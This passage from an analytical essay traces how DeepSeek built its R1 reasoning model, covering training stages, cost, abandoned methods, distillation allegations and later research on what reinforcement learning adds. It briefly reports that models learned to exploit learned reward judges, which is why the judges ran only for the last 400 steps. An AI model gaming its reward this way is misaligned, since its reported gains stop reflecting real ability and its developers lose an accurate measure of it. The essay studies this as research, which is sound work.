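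4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, using rules to score reasoning and learned judges to score helpfulness and safety. The judges were active only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when training went on for longer.

The table shows how scores changed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the versions after the first three stages.

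| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 75.8% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 66.1% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 71.5% |

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and four points lower on the GPQA science questions. R1-Zero's simpler training had therefore already produced nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. On programming, however, R1's Codeforces rating was almost 600 points higher than R1-Zero's. Nearly half of that increase came in the last stage of training, although the paper calls that stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal.

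R1 roughly matched o1. It scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024 against 79.2 for the December version of o1, and its Codeforces rating was 2,029 against 2,061. DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's published scores for this comparison because it had difficulty getting access to o1 from China. On AIME 2025, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80. R1 was further behind on short factual questions, with 30 per cent against 47, and on a multi-language code-editing test, with 53 against 62. Interconnects wrote at the time that o1 was probably still the better model.

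Interconnects also judged that the first two stages were scaled-up versions of ideas that people had already discussed extensively, and that the last two were new applications of known techniques. The recipe also included many modest details, some of them DeepSeek's own. For instance, the researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so that an answer could become eleven times as probable before clipping took effect. They report that lower values hurt performance and that higher ones could make training unstable, and they credit the choice to Zhibin Gou, a member of the team.

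### The cost

Training cost much less than many people expected. The *Nature* supplement gives the time on Nvidia's H800 chips, priced at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour:

| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training on 512 chips took a little over eight days for R1-Zero and a little over three for R1. The $294,000 total excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news report. It also excludes salaries and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on smaller models. So $294,000 is the cost of using the recipe for someone who already has it and a suitable base model, and developing the recipe cost more.

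Even so, the reinforcement learning cost only about a twentieth as much as training the base model, so any company that could afford to pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V3 could also have afforded this step. A shortage of computing power may have held back small research groups in 2022 and 2023, but it cannot have stopped Google, Meta or Anthropic.

The published recipe has gaps. DeepSeek released the weights and a sample of the data, but not the full training set, which Interconnects considers crucial. The reported figures also conflict. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 in total, which the paper reports as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the supplement lists only 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning questions. Either R1-Zero used a larger set than the supplement lists, or one of the figures is wrong.

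### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

In early 2024, the DeepSeekMath researchers planned to try tree search and better methods of judging individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek later tried both but did not use them in R1.

DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping step judges. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect on a large scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge, so researchers must keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek still found step judges useful for choosing among finished answers, as OpenAI's published experiments had also shown, but they did not help enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

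DeepSeek modeled the tree search on AlphaGo's. A model split its answer into parts and explored alternatives for each, while a second network estimated which partial answers were promising. There are far more ways to continue a text than there are moves in a Go position, so DeepSeek capped how many the search explored, and it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train well, so the model did not steadily improve itself as AlphaGo had.

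DeepSeek's early experiments with small models failed too. Its models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME after reinforcement learning, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The gains appeared only with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, so anyone who tested the idea only on small models could have concluded that it did not work. But DeepSeek later got a clear improvement from a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had built for mathematics, so size was not the only factor.

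These failures explain how a simple idea can take years to adopt. The successful recipe has fewer parts than the methods it replaced, but DeepSeek had to find out which of several reasonable research programmes to abandon. In a hypothetical case, four approaches look equally promising, only one works at scale, and a fair trial of each takes two months. A laboratory that tries them one at a time, in random order, needs five months on average to finish the successful trial, while one that already knows which approach works needs two. DeepSeek published its list of failures with R1, so anyone who reads it can save time in the same way.

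OpenAI gave away less when it launched o1, since it did not tell competitors to leave out search or step judges. DeepSeek's account does not mention o1 helping it decide what to leave out.

### How independent the discovery was

The best evidence for independence is DeepSeek's own earlier research. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO and used it to train a model on mathematics seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Its first author, Zhihong Shao, is a core contributor to R1, as is Junxiao Song, who proposed the algorithm and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics.

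DeepSeek also moved quickly, releasing an early reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview. That timing makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the work was under way before September. The later R1-Zero run took only eight days, and a team with the software and the questions ready could have done a lot in ten weeks.

In late January 2025 Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. This is some evidence of DeepSeek's independence, because Chen had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's originality. But he credited DeepSeek with only some of the core ideas, so it may have missed others or learned them elsewhere, and his statement also served as a reminder that OpenAI got there first.

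In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek says that it experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised maths model, "prior to the launch" of o1, to make sure that the base model had never seen the output of a reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. If DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch in September 2024, it had found the main effect independently. But the sentence may mean only that Alibaba released the model before o1, which would be enough to rule out exposure to a reasoning model's output. The results include AIME 2025, so DeepSeek did at least some of the testing long after the launch.

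Even if every part of the recipe was DeepSeek's own, OpenAI had already shown that the method worked at scale. Knowing that a method works makes it much easier to keep a run going for thousands of steps, or to retry an experiment that failed on a small model with one that costs millions of dollars. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it needed this encouragement.

### The distillation allegation

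The more serious challenge to R1's independence is that DeepSeek may have trained it on OpenAI's outputs. In the week after the release, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had proof of distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in a television interview that there was "substantial evidence" of it. But Sacks did not describe the evidence, and OpenAI declined to give *Fortune* details, according to Nolan (2025) in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's open research.

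Companies other than DeepSeek were also suspected. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI researchers believed several competitors were using o1 to generate training data for their own reasoning models.

The allegation could mean at least three things, some of which matter more than others. The web data used to train DeepSeek's base model may have included text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may have fine-tuned its model on answers from OpenAI's models. Or it may have trained on o1's reasoning and so copied the ability in dispute.

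DeepSeek admits the first, saying in the supplement that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers from OpenAI's models and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. Every developer that trains on recent web pages has this problem to some degree. The supplement gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released, so this text should have come from OpenAI's conventional models. It could still have helped, since worked solutions from GPT-4 would make a base model more likely to get some answers right, and GRPO depends on those correct answers.

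In response to questions from the *Nature* referees, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* that this rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was one of the referees. According to *Scientific American*, Tunstall could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples, but thought that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe showed it was probably good enough without them.

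R1-Zero is another reason to doubt that copying was essential. DeepSeek did not fine-tune it on anyone's examples, so if the paper describes the run truthfully, there was no obvious way for o1's outputs to enter its training. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on the AIME, and the later training stages raised that by two points. Copied examples in those stages could explain R1's smoother writing and perhaps part of its progress in programming, but they could explain little of its mathematical ability.

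The fine-tuning data are the weaker part of DeepSeek's defence. The first version of the paper listed several sources for the readable chains of thought, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers", and Interconnects' summary of that list does not name the models. The *Nature* supplement is more specific and describes chains that began with R1-Zero. DeepSeek has not released the data, so outsiders cannot check this description against them.

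It is also unclear how useful o1 would have been as a source, since users saw only a summary of its chains of thought. Nolan suggests that the step-by-step answers might still have been enough to help train a rival. They could certainly help, but they leave out the failed attempts and corrections that distinguish a reasoning model. Full chains would have been far more useful. In DeepSeek's own tests, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6 per cent on the AIME after training on R1's outputs, compared with 47.0 per cent when it was trained by reinforcement learning instead.

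Accusations became more detailed in 2026, but they mostly concern later models. In February, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo about DeepSeek's methods for training R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In the memo, OpenAI accuses DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from US models and of hiding where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to a Reuters report in The News. Just Security describes a campaign against Anthropic's Claude in which DeepSeek in effect used the model as a judge to score answers for reinforcement learning. That would be a different kind of help from copying chains of thought, and it would replace the scorer, the hardest part of the recipe to build for tasks without a checkable answer.

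In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that, in the agencies' view, the Chinese government probably knew about this. DeepSeek was developing R1 in late 2024, but this overlap does not show that it used the tokens for R1. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*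 (2026) covered new allegations about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's newer models.

The public evidence doesn't establish that DeepSeek created R1 by distilling US models, though some people treat the question as settled. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack and that its own paper described using external data to improve the model. In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained OpenAI-generated text but denies adding it deliberately, and it names its own models when describing R1's reasoning data. Evidence that DeepSeek distilled US models in 2025 or 2026 makes it more plausible that it also did so in 2024, but doesn't show that R1 depended on distilling them.

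### What each account implies about lumpiness

If DeepSeek discovered the method on its own, it did so within about a year of OpenAI. Two independent discoveries so close together would be likely if base models had become strong enough for a known idea to start working, and they would be evidence against a secret insight that could have kept OpenAI ahead for long. They would not show how large the gain was, because two groups can find the same large improvement at the same time.

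If DeepSeek had the parts but needed o1 to show that they were worth combining, the four months between o1-preview and R1 measure how fast a company can follow a public demonstration, not how long OpenAI's lead would have lasted if it had kept its work secret. No competitor released a comparable model in the ten or eleven months between OpenAI's convincing internal results and o1-preview's launch. On this account, the idea was easy to copy but its value was hard to recognise, which supports Yudkowsky's side more than the short public lag suggests.

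If DeepSeek depended on o1's outputs, DeepSeek's short lag behind OpenAI mainly reflects OpenAI's decision to sell access to its model. The method might then have been much harder to find than R1 suggests, and a company that kept its best model to itself could stay ahead for longer. R1-Zero and the Qwen2-Math experiment are the main evidence against this account, because both show large gains from a recipe that doesn't involve copying from a reasoning model.

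The second account seems most likely. DeepSeek had most of the parts in early 2024 but planned to pursue other methods. Its priorities changed between February and November, which may have been because of o1 or because of its own results with larger models. The paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for correct answers alone produce long chains of thought, but it gives no date for that result. A date before September 2024 would be strong evidence for independent discovery.

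R1-Zero also bears on the older argument about AlphaGo Zero. Both systems did better after their developers removed human demonstrations, and both were simpler than the methods they replaced, as Yudkowsky would expect of a powerful general technique. But AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go, whereas R1-Zero started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text. DeepSeek could do without human examples of reasoning only because its base model had already learned from so much human writing, which fits Hanson's long-held view that accumulated content would matter more than any single clever method.

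## Later experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

After DeepSeek published R1, researchers at universities and companies could repeat its training on small open models and change one ingredient at a time. They found that the method is simple and sometimes needs very little data, but that it achieves almost nothing on a weaker or differently trained base model. Part of the success of reasoning models therefore comes from pretraining, which many companies were gradually improving in parallel.

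### Creating ability or bringing it out

A reasoning model regularly solves problems that its base model usually gets wrong. RL may have given it a new ability, or may have made it do reliably what it could already do now and then. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Since nobody knows $p$, researchers collect $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

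$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. They then average over all the problems in a test.

That average can favour different models at different values of $k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10 per cent of attempts. After RL, it solves one of them in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 10 to 30 per cent, but its pass@64 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

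Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models were ahead on a single attempt, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on 500 easier ones from MATH:

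| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

RL more than doubled the model's score on a single attempt, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly as training went on. On AIME 2024, another RL-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed a similar effect in DeepSeekMath a year earlier, on one model and two tests.

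Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest ones it had solved. There were seven of these, one of them ambiguous. For five of the other six, they found at least one sound chain of thought. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

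Base models sometimes correct themselves, too. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by TikTok's owner ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses an AIME question about the belongings of 900 residents to illustrate how RL produces reflection. The trained model calculates that 54.75 people own all four items, notes that the number must be whole and tries another approach. But Yue and colleagues print an answer to the same question in which Qwen2.5-7B, before any RL, gets a negative number of residents, starts again twice and reaches the correct answer, 73. They picked this example by hand from many attempts, so the behaviour may be rare in the base model.

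These experiments were short. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model past its base model. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer training did so, widening the range of problems a model could solve. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) notes that ProRL's gains came on synthetic tasks where the base models were weak, whereas the negative results came from standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well.

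The researchers tested this explanation by building their own small models, of 100 million parameters, so that they knew everything the models had seen. They pretrained the models on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied RL to problems of various lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. When the researchers applied RL to problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, pass@128 improved, even on problems of 15 to 20 operations that appeared in neither stage of training. Applying RL directly to problems of 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed, did not bring such gains.

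In another experiment, the researchers changed the setting of the word problems, for instance from a zoo to a school. When two-operation examples from the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skills to that setting. At 1 per cent, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, but no experiment on a commercial model offers this much control over what the model had learned before RL.

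*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that RL can reward only what a model sometimes gets right, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new ways of reasoning. But it can work up to them through easier problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes long solutions possible by improving small steps that the model can already do. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Whether RL "created" that solution or made existing skills more reliable is then largely a question of wording.

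A more informative reward can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9 per cent of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised the success rate to 10.2 per cent. When a second model also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92.2 per cent. This shows that a limit seen with simple rewards need not apply to RL in general. But the researchers wrote the scoring for one problem whose solution they knew, and DeepSeek had given up on using models to judge intermediate steps in large-scale training.

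The distinction matters less to most users than to researchers, because a base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. It matters more to the dispute over lumpy progress, because an ability already in the base model was also within reach of every company with a similar model.

### What the base model has to bring

Clay and colleagues also measured how much initial success RL needs. They rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation and compared how often each did so before and after training:

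| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The table shows how a moderate difference at the start can lead to near-certain success for one model and failure for another. However, the models also differ in other ways, and the task was reciting a quotation rather than reasoning.

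Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found a similar threshold within a single model. The developers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, released copies from many points in its training. Mao and colleagues trained these copies with the same 500 steps of RL on newly generated school arithmetic. A copy from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, improved by 0.4 percentage points on average. A copy from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, improved by 79.5 points, from 2.5 to 82 per cent.

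A model's score before RL was a poor guide to how much RL would improve it. Two copies that both started at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs. Some of the hidden ability may have been arithmetic that the later copy could already do but did not present in the required form. Either way, a company could not have known from its base model's test scores alone that RL had begun to work. It had to try RL again on each new model, and a failure in one year was weak evidence about the next.

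However, OLMo-2 did not become ready to benefit from RL on every task at the same time. After 462 billion tokens, RL already brought it to 97.5 per cent on questions that required looking up invented facts, but to only 8.5 per cent on the arithmetic. If larger models behave the same way, the gains from RL would have spread from task to task as base models improved, making the overall change smoother than the change on any one test.

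How much a model gains from RL depends on more than its size and the quantity of text it was trained on. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps of the same RL, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30.

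The researchers had noticed that Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing approaches before any RL, while Llama rarely did. To test whether this explained the gap between the models, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits. RL then brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. This worked even when every solution in the fine-tuning data was wrong, so Llama was learning the habits rather than the answers. Chains of thought filled with meaningless placeholders did not help, which rules out extra length as the explanation.

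Llama also matched Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web text that the researchers had selected and adapted to contain more of these habits. This is probably the most important result for the larger question, because it traces the success of RL to the kind of text a company includes in pretraining, possibly with no thought of RL. It also suggests that someone could have competently tried the method on a Llama model in 2023 or 2024 and still drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

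### When the reward hardly matters

Some base models were so ready that they improved even when the reward was wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with five different rewards. It started at 49.4 per cent on 500 MATH problems and gained the following:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
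| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some worse.

One clue is that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in about 90 per cent of answers or more. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of RL's effect on these models is to make them use code more. But this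 can explain only part of the improvement. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a rise from 65 to 90 per cent would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, whereas the actual gain was 21.

The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* suggests how a random reward can push a model in a consistent direction. The clipping rule in GRPO, which limits how far each update can go, slightly favours whatever the model already tends to do, and for Qwen this happened to help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead suggests contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the 500 MATH problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 per cent. On AIME 2025, which is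 newer than the model, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Contamination cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues saw gains on arithmetic problems that they had just generated. One copy of OLMo-2, saved soon after its developers switched to more carefully chosen text, improved by 26.8 points on average, but only four of the eight runs reached a high score. Copies from slightly later in training often gained nothing or got worse. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards cut a newer OLMo model's GSM8K score from 86 to about 32 per cent.

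The experiments with random rewards matter because they show how much of a measured gain can come from the base model, and because so much open research on RL relies on Qwen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that some papers understate the base model's performance. They argue that RL should at least beat a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

### How little is enough

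Reinforcement learning can improve a suitable base model with few training steps or very little data. Gandhi and colleagues used TinyZero, a small public reproduction of R1-Zero, and found that a 3-billion-parameter model gave longer, more accurate answers after about 30 steps. In another experiment, which Shao, Li and colleagues repeated, RL on a single mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH problems by 26 points. With few exceptions, training on a single problem did not improve models from other families.

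Training a model to copy another model's reasoning takes even less effort than RL. *s1* (2025) produced a capable reasoning model without RL by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 questions with chains of thought from one of Google's reasoning models. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a Qwen base model of the same size, and fine-tuning on R1's outputs scored more than 25 points higher than RL on AIME 2024.

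Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it beat its base model at every value of $k$. They concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas the RL they studied did not. The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the training of R1 itself. The result is still a problem for the view that RL only brings out what a model already has, because the smaller model evidently learned something from R1 that it did not find by itself.

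These results all suggest that once one strong reasoning model exists and its chains of thought are available, other companies can build weaker ones cheaply. But a small model that does well at Countdown or on one mathematics test does not match o1, so the low cost of these reproductions is not a good estimate of the cost of catching up with the leader.

### The tuning that followed

Repeating DeepSeek's results in full took more work. When Yu and colleagues applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, they reached only 30 per cent on AIME 2024, well below DeepSeek's 47 per cent for the same base model. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. They then added five changes, one after another:

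| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cuts off | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens become more probable in one update | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, including those in long answers | 42% |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

None of these changes is a large idea, but together they added 20 points to the score. The second, for instance, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 1 per cent could rise only to 1.2 per cent before clipping, so the model was slow to adopt unusual but useful steps. The last change removes questions from which GRPO learns nothing. The individual gains of one or two points could be noise on a test of 30 problems, and the size of each gain depends on the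 order in which the researchers made the changes.

The base model had scored close to zero, so the simple method accounted for 30 of the 50 points and the refinements for 20. That is lumpy by Hanson's locomotive test. It also shows how much of a recipe a detailed paper can leave out. Yu and colleagues needed the refinements to overtake DeepSeek's result, and they published them with their code and data eight weeks after R1.

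Such refinements may matter less in shorter runs with shorter answers. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, including GRPO, PPO and DAPO, under those conditions. DAPO beat GRPO by about five points on the training problems, but by little more than one point on new problems. Several of DAPO's changes deal with very long answers, so they probably help most in long runs that produce them.

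Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, nearly three times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1's reinforcement learning and data preparation. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes it, the reward after an amount of compute $C$ is

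$$r_C=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward before training, $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. If $B=1$, reaching 90 per cent of the possible gain takes nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and reaching 99 per cent takes 99 times $C_{\text{mid}}$. The middle of the curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, like the lines OpenAI published for o1.

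The formula distinguishes refinements that raise the ceiling $A$ from those that only help a model approach it sooner. It also lets researchers judge a change from the early part of a run. Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and predicted the curve of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its start. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely. A company that can forecast like this can improve the method through routine testing instead of waiting for another insight.

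Of the choices tested in the survey, model size mattered most. With a sixth of the RL compute, a much larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the level of performance that training could eventually reach, though they slowed progress at first. So even after the idea is known and the algorithm is well tuned, a better base model improves results more than most refinements do.

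### A small idea and a threshold

These experiments support the view that reasoning models arrived late because RL on chains of thought did little until base models were good enough. Once a model solved problems often enough to learn from the rewards, the same simple training could produce a large gain within days. Yudkowsky could fairly call that gain a jump, but ordinary progress in pretraining, which was never one company's secret, made it possible.

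How well this account fits o1 is uncertain. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many used Qwen models released around the same time as o1 or later. Some of those Qwen models may have learned from text written by stronger models. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the training on the base model its researchers had in 2023 to find out how close that model was to the threshold.

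If the threshold is real, two companies whose base models are six months apart would become able to use the method about six months apart, even if both knew of it from the start. Some of the delay before a rival's first reasoning model would then be time spent improving its base model rather than discovering or copying OpenAI's idea.

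## When the other labs caught up, and how to measure the lag

DeepSeek let the public try a reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and within 165 days at least seven companies besides OpenAI had released one. On the test of exclusivity, OpenAI's lead was short for a method worth roughly a year of ordinary progress. People usually give the lag as about four months, the time from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1. Other reasonable start and end points give lags from one month to more than a year.

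### The releases after o1-preview

The table shows when each company first presented its model and how the model scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. A dash means the data include no score.

| Model | Company | First public date | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | – |
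| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | – |
| o1 (full version) | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 136.2 (January version) |
| Step R-mini | StepFun | 16 January 2025 | 126 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | – |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 | 139.1 |
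| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 144.6 |
| Magistral Small | Mistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 | 134.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 573 | 152.6 |

The dates mark different kinds of events. Some of the early models were previews, and StepFun's was experimental. xAI presented Grok 3 in February but did not offer it to software developers until 9 April. Using the April date would make its lag 209 days instead of 158. The Grok 3 score is probably for a version without the reasoning mode, since the smaller Grok-3 mini scored higher, at 141.0.

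Releasing a reasoning model is also easier than matching OpenAI's. Magistral Small came out nine months after o1-preview and still scored slightly lower. However, it is a small model, and the data omit a stronger one that Mistral had. Lee (2025), in *I spent two days testing DeepSeek R1*, judged Google's December model not quite as good as o1 and its January update about level with R1. On ten common-sense questions, a more expensive version of o1 got five right, Google's model got four, and R1 got three. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, but Lee thought all three were better than o1-preview.

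### Kimi k1.5, a second recipe

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and published a report on how it had trained the model. R1 attracted far more attention, probably in part because DeepSeek also released the model's weights. But the Kimi report is valuable evidence because it shows that a second team reached similar results with a different algorithm.

Kimi k1.5 accepts images as well as text. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model solved 77.5 per cent of AIME problems and 96.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, compared with 79.8 and 97.3 per cent for R1. It reached the 94th percentile on Codeforces and scored 74.9 per cent on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images. The team described these results as matching o1.

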